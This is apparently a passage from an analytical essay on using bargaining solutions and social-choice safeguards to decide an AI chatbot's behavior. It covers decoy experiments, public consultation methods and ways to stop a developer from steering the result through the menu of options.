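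The decoys mainly helped the less unequal of the original options. Adding (30,130) made (40,120) the middle option but did not significantly increase its share, and an even more extreme decoy, (5,155), did no better. Policy X, the chatbot that tailors its dosing advice to each user, is a similar decoy because it makes frank answers look moderate. Policy X moved the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from Q to P, but these results suggest that it would have less effect on people bargaining for themselves. Galeotti and colleagues similarly expect a manager's decoy to work better for a job candidate with broad appeal than for one who divides opinion.

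Decoys also had little effect when the menu offered an equal split that paid well. About 92% of pairs chose (60,60) over (40,120), and no added option changed that share significantly. This may be why the earlier experiments seemed to support IIA, as their participants could always choose equal payoffs.

### Which solution fits best?

On Galeotti and colleagues' menus, the egalitarian solution picks the most common agreement whenever it selects a single option. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both choose (40,120) over (65,55) and over (60,60), whereas most pairs of participants chose the other option. Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts the direction of the three significant compromise effects in the table. Adding (80,20) breaks its tie between (40,60) and (60,40) in favor of (60,40). Adding (120,40) raises the first person's best case to 120, which moves the solution from (40,120) to (65,55)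 or (50,50), whichever is on the menu. None of the three solutions predicts the effect of adding (55,45), which none of them selects and which leaves the ideal point unchanged.

In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) compared the Nash and egalitarian solutions more directly. In their experiment, 150 students bargained as buyers and sellers over how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Some buyers had 315 tokens, more than they could need, and paid about 120 on average. Others had only 60 or 30. The experiment tests whether anyone loses when the feasible set grows. It doesn't test IIA, because the smaller budgets ruled out the usual agreement.

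The table shows the gains of the buyer and the seller, in points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky figures are calculated from the experiment's payoff formulas.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (54, 20) | (57, 18) | (26, 26) | (28, 25) |
| 60 | (58, 33) | (60, 32) | (42, 42) | (42, 41) |
| 315 | (51.5, 51.5) | (51.5, 51.5) | (51.5, 51.5) | (51, 51) |

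Buyers did better with 315 tokens than with 60, as the egalitarian solution predicts. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predict the opposite. Equality reduced the combined gain of the pairs with 30 tokens to about 53 points, from the 74 that the Nash agreement would have produced. Buyers and sellers both opened with offers that favored themselves and moved towards an equal split as they bargained.

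*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites this experiment as evidence for a solution closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the results support the egalitarian solution.

Navarro and Veszteg's results are less clear-cut. Of the three solutions, the egalitarian one came closest to the agreements on average, but the Nash solution exactly matched more of them (28%, against 24% for the egalitarian and 13% for Kalai–Smorodinsky). A simpler rule, which divides the money equally unless that would leave one side below its disagreement payoff, came closer than all three. In that case, the rule gives that side its disagreement payoff and the other side the rest.

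That rule equalizes total payoffs, while the egalitarian solution equalizes gains over disagreement. In one version of the task, disagreement was worth 30 to one side and 60 to the other. Equal gains would have given them 90 and 120, but the most common agreement was 100 each. In about 15% of all agreements, one side accepted less than it would have received by walking away, which all three solutions rule out.

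These comparisons treat money as if it were utility. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, prove that the result can depend on this assumption. If researchers see only how people divide various sums of money, and disagreement always gives everyone the same fixed amount, then any data that fit the Nash solution under some utility functions also fit the egalitarian solution under others. The groups in the chatbot dispute have no common currency, so they might find it harder to recognize an equal outcome and settle on it.

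### Should a fair rule copy these agreements?

Evidence that people's agreements depend on the menu doesn't show that a fair rule's outcomes should depend on it. Nydegger and Owen observed that irrational behavior in an experiment would not undermine the logic of an axiom. Participants were also trying to reach a deal before a deadline, and a decoy may have helped by making one option stand out. Adding decoys shortened the time to agreement by about 8% to 13%. A developer that applies a formula to ratings has no such coordination problem.

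The experiments also only partly fit the main fairness argument against IIA, which is that a group's best case should affect what it gets. On two menus, adding (120,40) improved one person's best case and moved agreements in that person's favor, as it should under this argument. But the cap on Player 1 and the tax on one farmer worsened one side's best case, and most agreements did not change. Adding (55,45) changed nobody's best case and still moved agreements. So did adding (30,30), which was worse for both people than either original option but raised the share choosing (65,55) from 75% to 85%. A fair arbitrator has no obvious reason to respond to an offer that both sides like less than anything else on the menu.

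### When the ratings depend on the menu

Decoys could still affect a formula's result by changing the ratings that groups give the policies. If adding a policy changes how a group rates the others, IIA no longer applies, because it assumes fixed utilities.

Policy D, under which the chatbot volunteers doses and drops its warnings, is worth (10,1) and doesn't change the Nash outcome when the other ratings stay fixed. But suppose P looks less alarming to the parents when compared with D, and they raise their rating of P from 4 to 5. P's Nash product then rises from 32 to 40, which beats Q's 36. P also wins under Kalai–Smorodinsky, with a smallest fraction of 0.625 against 0.6 for Q. The egalitarian solution stays at Q unless the parents rate P above 6.

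Whether groups would change their ratings in this way depends on why decoys work. If a decoy only helps bargainers coordinate, ratings that each group gives separately should stay the same, and the Nash solution keeps its protection. Galeotti and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind for their results. But they also cite attraction and compromise effects when people choose alone among products, job candidates or election candidates, with nobody to coordinate with. They also suggest that people may judge each option against the worst payoff on the list. A decoy would then work much like policy Z did when the developer set the disagreement point at each group's worst listed policy.

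Replacing human raters with AI models may not remove the problem. Some models return a probability or score for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that software often compares these probabilities across different lists. Such comparisons are safe only if the model satisfies Luce's version of IIA, which requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is on the list.

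*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), citing work by Rajput and colleagues, reports that such models systematically violate this condition. Adding a decoy shifted the scores of existing options by 3% to 12%, depending on the model and on how similar the decoy was to them. The guide mainly covers software that uses these models to choose among tools, and models that stand in for groups of people might behave differently.

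Shifts of that size could change a close result. On the original menu, Q beats P under the Nash solution by 36 to 32. If adding D led a model representing Group 1 to score P 7% higher and Q 7% lower, P would win by about 34.2 to 33.5.

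## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

A developer can apply a bargaining rule honestly and still steer the result by choosing the candidate behaviors. Most safeguards therefore have someone else choose them or fix the rule's other inputs before anyone does. Some safeguards come from work on AI, and others come from theory and would need adapting.

| Safeguard | Origin | Moves it targets |
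|---|---|---|
| Open nomination, random panels, independent organizers | AI governance and public consultation | Deleting and adding options |
| Searching all possible behaviors | AI research | Deleting and adding options |
| Alternating proposals | Bargaining theory | One side controlling the offers |
| Proportional vetoes | Voting theory, since adapted to AI | Adding options that one group hates |
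| Fixed disagreement point and scale | Bargaining theory | Staging, shifting the baseline, decoys |
| Published record of rejected options | An inference from theorems about deletion | Deleting options |
| Exclusion criteria set in advance | AI governance | Deleting options on the pretext of safety |

### Who lists the options

Public consultations on AI start from a remit, the question the organizers put to participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such consultations by how much power a company gives up. At level 1 of its Democracy Levels framework, the company chooses the remit and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, the company must carry out the result unless a process or criteria it fixed beforehand allow it to amend or veto the decision. At level 3, the result is binding if it is feasible and within the remit.

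A company at level 3 can still decide what to ask. The chatbot's developer could promise to obey the outcome, then offer only P (frank answers) and R (refusal), leaving out the compromise Q (safety information without doses). At level 4, the company commits to starting a binding process whenever a stated condition is met, so it can't avoid a question by never raising it. Democratic bodies decide when and how such processes run only at level 5. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels with a poor process, which could bind a company to a bad decision. Their checklist for assessing a process covers whether the people who propose decisions are representative, as well as those who make them.

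Open nomination is the simplest way to prevent the developer from controlling the list of candidate behaviors. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* used it in 2023 with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Taiwan's digital ministry. In the Anthropic assembly, which used collective constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles. Anthropic combined overlapping statements and trained an experimental model on the resulting 75 principles.

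Under the Nash solution, open nomination prevents the developer from winning by deleting Q, because either group can put it back. Decoys remain harmless, but a group can still nominate a policy that wins. If Group 1, the harm-reduction workers, nominates F, worth (13,3), F beats Q with a Nash product of 39 to Q's 36. Group 2, the parents, can then tie with F by nominating its mirror image, worth (3,13). If the groups can use lotteries, an even mix of the two policies is worth (8,8), and both groups do better than under Q. Without lotteries, whoever breaks the tie chooses between the two policies.

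Open nomination is riskier under Kalai–Smorodinsky because a group can change the outcome by nominating a decoy. Group 1 can nominate X, worth (16,1), which moves the outcome from Q to P. If Group 2 then nominates its own decoy Y, worth (1,16), Q wins again. But Group 1 could respond with a more extreme decoy, so the result may depend on which group is better at inventing policies it loves. Nominators have less influence under the egalitarian rule because decoys don't affect the outcome, apart from ties.

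Nominations also have to be moderated. According to Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, the Anthropic assembly dropped two statements because participants split into opposing camps over them. A statement about prioritizing marginalized communities had 56% in favor and 25% against, and one about correcting historical injustices had 58% in favor and 27% against. The organizers had also screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI, to avoid off-topic statements.

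A similar consensus test on the chatbot menu might remove P and R, which each please one group, and keep Q, which all three rules choose over P and R anyway. But the test might also remove F, which would have won under Nash. An organizer who sets the consensus threshold therefore makes part of the decision before anyone applies the bargaining rule.

A randomly selected panel could set the remit instead. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could settle questions about how the process should work. By contrast, a speaker in a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital participation, recommends that the general public set the agenda online and a group chosen by lottery work towards consensus. The Deliberative Democracy Digest reports that the Democratic Odyssey, a citizens' assembly spanning several European countries, also held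 an open consultation on its remit, though not about AI.

If a panel writes the menu of candidate behaviors, chooses the fallback and controls the timing, the developer can't use any of these to steer the outcome, whichever bargaining rule is used. But the panel needs to know which behaviors are possible. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* lists three ways to set a remit: a procedural trigger, a decision by the commissioning organization, or an outside process such as a campaign by civil society groups. The foundation adds that remits usually concentrate on values and trade-offs and leave aside technical questions, such as what options exist for achieving a goal. If the developer's engineers decide which behaviors are possible, they still determine what is on the menu.

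Experts who disagree could help reveal options missing from the menu. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes four national forums on chatbots in which participants weighed specific proposals and questioned panels of competing experts. But panels are expensive. The AI & Democracy Foundation says intensive ones can take more than forty hours of each member's time, often paid. A panel can also be biased if one group holds most of the seats and the panel writes the menu by majority vote.

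A third proposed safeguard is to use independent organizers. Ovadya and colleagues recommend separating the body that runs a process from the company that acts on the result, partly to prevent fraud. The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from the AI developers it worked with and kept editorial control. This independence makes it harder for a developer to quietly edit the menu of behaviors, but the developer still controls what happens afterwards. OpenAI responded to its own assembly by expressing support for public input, but didn't describe any specific steps it had taken.

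### Replacing the list with a search

If every possible behavior is already an option, nobody can add or delete one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) pursues this idea for written statements. It cites the 2016 Brexit referendum, where the ballot left out an intermediate option that might have had more support.

Their process produces a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions.

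1. Participants describe their views in their own words.

2. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any given statement.

3. The model also writes new statements for chosen sets of participants. It can aim, for example, for the statement that is best for the least satisfied member of a set.

4. The process adds statements to the list one at a time and matches each to an equal share of the participants.

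Suppose a process matches each of 100 participants to one of five statements, so a group of 20 is large enough to deserve its own. Fish and colleagues prove that if any 20 participants all reach a given level of agreement with another statement, at least one of them also reaches that level with the statement they were matched to. The guarantee covers every well-formed statement on the topic, including those nobody wrote. In a trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 people said their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally".

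The proof assumes that the language model answers perfectly. If the model overlooks Q when asked for a compromise, the effect is the same as deleting Q. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantees to models whose answers are approximately optimal, but someone still has to measure how close to optimal a model's answers are.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, search over behaviors instead of statements. They describe an AI system by the situations it can face and the actions it can take in each. A behavior is a set of frequencies, one for each combination of situation and action, and the possible behaviors form a convex shape. They score a behavior for each person by the share of the shape's volume made up of behaviors that person likes less. This score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and the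 developer never writes a list of policies.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by numerical features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. One list of numbers, called the model's impact, can then summarize its effect on everyone. The feasible impacts form a convex set, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. A designer can therefore search the whole set for the impact with the highest total welfare, subject to a minimum welfare for each person.

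In a test on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses, maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than a model that picked responses at random, and so did ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. With a minimum welfare level in place, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. One possible minimum is the highest level that everyone can reach together, which gives a form of the egalitarian solution. A designer could also maximize the Nash product over the same set, although the paper does not.

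These methods give the menu-maker's power to whoever sets the boundaries of the search. In Alamdari and colleagues' method, whoever defines the situations and actions decides what counts as possible. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, the boundaries depend on the features and on the questions the model is expected to face. If the features leave out whether advice suits the user's weight, the method cannot distinguish X from P. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustable settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave open who should set them.

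Blair and Larson, whose method builds statements token by token, compare a narrowed search to an election in which not every eligible candidate runs. They note that widening the search can only raise the best Nash product. However, some groups may still end up worse off. Adding F, for example, raises the best Nash product but halves Group 2's gain.

A complete search also has to include any decoy the developer could build. If X is one of these, it raises Group 1's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

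### Letting the groups shape the menu

The groups could also write the menu themselves by making each other offers. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, designed such a procedure for two parties with a continuous range of options. It fits a simple version of the chatbot dispute, although it was not designed for AI. Suppose the groups must choose the share of conversations in which the chatbot gives frank answers. Group 1 wants 100% and Group 2 wants 0%.

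1. Group 1 offers a set of options, such as every share from 50% to 100%.

2. Group 2 can choose an option from that set, which ends the game. Its best choice here is 50%.

3. If Group 2 refuses, it must offer a set at least as large as Group 1's, such as every share from 0% to 50%.

4. Group 1 must then choose from Group 2's set. Its best choice is again 50%.

The size requirement discourages greedy offers. If Group 1 offers only 80% to 100%, Group 2 can refuse and offer 0% to 20%, leaving Group 1 with 20% at best. If Group 1 offers 30% to 100%, Group 2 accepts and chooses 30%. Group 1 therefore does best by offering exactly half the range.

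To state the general result, write ν(Lᵢ(x)) for the share of all options that party i likes no more than x, where ν is the chosen measure of size. The compromise is the option x with the largest value of:

min{ν(L₁(x)), ν(L₂(x))}

Echenique and Núñez prove that if both parties look ahead, the game always ends at a compromise, and any compromise can result. The theorem requires that at a compromise, each party could do slightly better by moving to some nearby option. An organizer can run the procedure without knowing what either party wants, but the parties need to predict each other's choices.

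One proposed safeguard replaces the three bargaining solutions with a rule that resembles the egalitarian solution but compares ranks instead of gains. Neither party can control the offers alone, but a third party that sets the range can. For example, if the developer rules out shares below 25%, the compromise rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though nobody would have settled below 25%.

The developer can also steer the compromise by choosing how to measure the size of a set of options. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make any efficient outcome the compromise, except those at which a party has its favorite. For example, if the developer counts options above 80% four times as heavily as the others, the compromise becomes 80%. Echenique and Núñez say that a measure should be a natural and accepted way to judge the size of a set, but they do not derive one from basic principles.

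Even duplicates can affect the measure. Suppose the groups apply the procedure to lotteries over P, Q and R and weight all lotteries equally, which gives a compromise worth (6,6). If the developer lists R twice, more of the lotteries favor Group 2, and the compromise becomes about (5.44, 6.56). The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes do not change.

Decoys can also change the outcome on finite lists. Economists have defined a finite version of the compromise by counting how many options each party likes no more than a given one, and have designed games with shortlists that lead to it. Q wins under this count on the original menu. Adding X and D, the two policies with the most extreme advice on doses, makes P the winner because P's count for Group 2 rises by two.

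Another safeguard gives each group the right to delete options. The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin devised for voting and Alamdari and colleagues adapted to AI behaviors, lets x% of the people veto about x% of the options. If two groups are equal in size, each can remove almost half of the possible shares of frank answers, so the outcome is close to 50% frank answers. If Group 1 has 60% of the people, the outcome is close to 60%. Unlike alternating offers, this method works for any number of people.

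Vetoes protect a group against one bad option but not against many. A developer that adds behaviors at Group 1's end of the range uses up Group 2's vetoes, much as X did in Dasgupta and Maskin's deletion game. Duplicates of R have the same effect as they do under the alternating offers.

Neither method includes a disagreement point, so a group could end up worse off than with no agreement unless the designer adds that option. Echenique and Núñez suggest studying a version in which either party can keep the status quo.

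### Fixing the other inputs first

A developer could announce the disagreement point before anyone nominates a policy and keep it fixed until the groups have settled everything. This safeguard follows from bargaining theory and would prevent staging under all three rules. In the earlier example, the unreliable model W could no longer become the fallback for the second stage, so all three rules would select (6,6).

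The drawback is that the developer must withdraw W if the second stage fails, even though both groups prefer W to nothing. The groups may doubt that the developer would do this. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether a company has the technical and legal means to bind itself to a decision, and whether it has made the commitment public. The same questions apply to a promised fallback.

Announcing a formula for the fallback is not enough if the formula depends on the menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a model that chooses at random between two responses. This random model is worth (6, 6) to the two groups if the responses follow P and R, but (12, 2.5) if they follow P and X. The same promise that nobody will do worse than under the random model therefore guarantees Group 2 only 2.5 instead of 6 when X replaces R.

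Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the developer can also fix each group's greatest possible gain in advance. If it fixes both at 8, adding X without lotteries leaves Q in place. With lotteries, each group's gain rises from 6 to about 6.53. Fixing these values in effect turns the rule into the egalitarian solution, with each group's gain divided by the value fixed for that group. Given free disposal, no group can then lose when the menu grows.

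Alamdari and colleagues use a similar scale, with each person's worst possible behavior at 0 and best at 1. As with Peitler and Schlag's fixed reference set, whoever defines what is possible also defines the scale. A fixed scale can become outdated as models improve, but updating it after the groups have submitted their ratings would allow the steering that the fixed scale was meant to prevent.

### Publishing what the developer rejected

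A published record could show outsiders whether the developer removed an option that would have changed the outcome, which none of the safeguards above does. The developer would list every policy that anyone nominated or drafted, with the reason for each rejection, and the groups would rate the rejected policies along with the others. Outsiders could then return the rejected policies to the candidate set and apply the bargaining rule again.

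No published proposal appears to require such a record for AI bargaining. The closest is a checklist by Ovadya and colleagues for assessing whether outsiders can access, understand and verify how a process worked, including the reasons and inputs behind its decisions. Fish and colleagues published their participants' full responses, and Blair and Larson later used data from that project to test a different method. Outsiders can therefore reuse such data, although Blair and Larson were not checking for deleted options.

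The Nash solution makes the record easy to audit. Without lotteries, a rejected policy matters only if its product of gains equals or exceeds the winner's. With lotteries, there is also a simple test. If the winner is worth (u₁, u₂) and the rejected policy is worth (r₁, r₂), restoring the policy changes the outcome only if:

(r₁ − d₁) / (u₁ − d₁) + (r₂ − d₂) / (u₂ − d₂) > 2

If the sum is above 2, moving a small amount of probability from the winner to the rejected policy would raise the product of gains. When the winner is worth (6,6), D scores about 1.83, so rejecting it made no difference. X scores about 2.83, so restoring it would change the outcome. A lottery's score is the average of the scores of its parts, so if every rejected policy scores 2 or less, restoring all of them together changes nothing.

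The effect of an audit is less clear under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The table shows the outcomes when the groups cannot use lotteries and outsiders restore X, its mirror image Y, or both.

| Policies restored | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Q | Q | Q |
| X (16,1) | Q | P | Q |
| Y (1,16) | Q | R | Q |
| X and Y | Q | Q | Q |

Group 1 could restore only X and accuse the developer of favoring Group 2, and Group 2 could do the reverse with Y. The developer would therefore need to specify in advance which sets of policies count as a fair test. Under the egalitarian rule without lotteries, auditors can check each policy separately. With lotteries, they also have to check combinations, because two policies that favor different groups can form a good mixture.

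Publishing the candidate policies may reveal dangerous or confidential information. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes AI companies for drafting their models' principles in private, but warns that disclosing details of training could help people get around that training. A bargaining audit needs less detail because all three rules use only the groups' utilities. The developer could publish a rejected policy's ratings and withhold its description, if an independent body confirms that the groups rated the real policy. However, a published record cannot include options that nobody thought of or wrote down.

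### When the developer has a good reason to delete

Some behaviors should be excluded from the candidates even if every participating group wants them, because the bargaining rules count only those groups' utilities and ignore harm to anyone else. Frazier quotes the red lines in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. These red lines prohibit the models from facilitating severe harms such as terrorism or the creation of biological weapons. Frazier also argues that which positions are out of bounds may itself be a question for the public.

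A developer can use safety as an excuse to remove a behavior. Suppose it removes P, saying that dosing advice is dangerous. That may be true, but the developer may also want to please the parents. Under the Democracy Levels framework, a company at level 2 can veto a decision only through a process or criteria fixed in advance. This partly addresses the problem, because a developer that writes its safety criteria before it sees the menu or the ratings has less opportunity to aim them at a particular group.

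The developer should also apply the criteria to every policy. A ban on giving doses would remove P, D and X, whichever group proposed them. If the developer removes P but keeps an equally risky policy that benefits its business, safety is a less convincing explanation for removing P. An independent reviewer could check whether the criteria were applied to every policy without knowing how the groups rated the policies.

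The developer's willingness to accept amendments provides further evidence. If its concern is that children might see the doses, Group 1 can propose P with an age check, worth (8,5). The amended P has a Nash product of 40 and beats Q when lotteries are not allowed. If the developer still refuses, it should have to explain what risk remains. It may have a good answer, such as that children can easily evade the check.

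Applying the bargaining rule again with the excluded policy restored shows how much scrutiny an exclusion needs. Under the Nash and egalitarian solutions, removing policy P leaves the outcome at (6,6), so the developer gains nothing by inventing a safety reason. If the excluded policy would have won, the exclusion affected the groups, but that doesn't by itself prove that the developer was steering the outcome, because a policy can be popular with the groups and still dangerous to others.

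Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, excluding a policy for safety can shift the outcome even when that policy would not have been chosen. With lotteries, removing P lowers Group 1's utility by 0.86, the same amount Group 2 lost when R was deleted. The developer could avoid this by still counting P when calculating each group's greatest possible gain, even though nobody can choose it.

If excluded policies still count, a group could benefit from nominating policies that it knows are too dangerous to release. For example, if Group 1 nominates X and the developer excludes it but still counts it, P beats Q on the menu without lotteries. But if excluded policies don't count, the developer can steer the outcome by excluding a group's favorite. The Nash and egalitarian solutions avoid this choice if the disagreement point is fixed.
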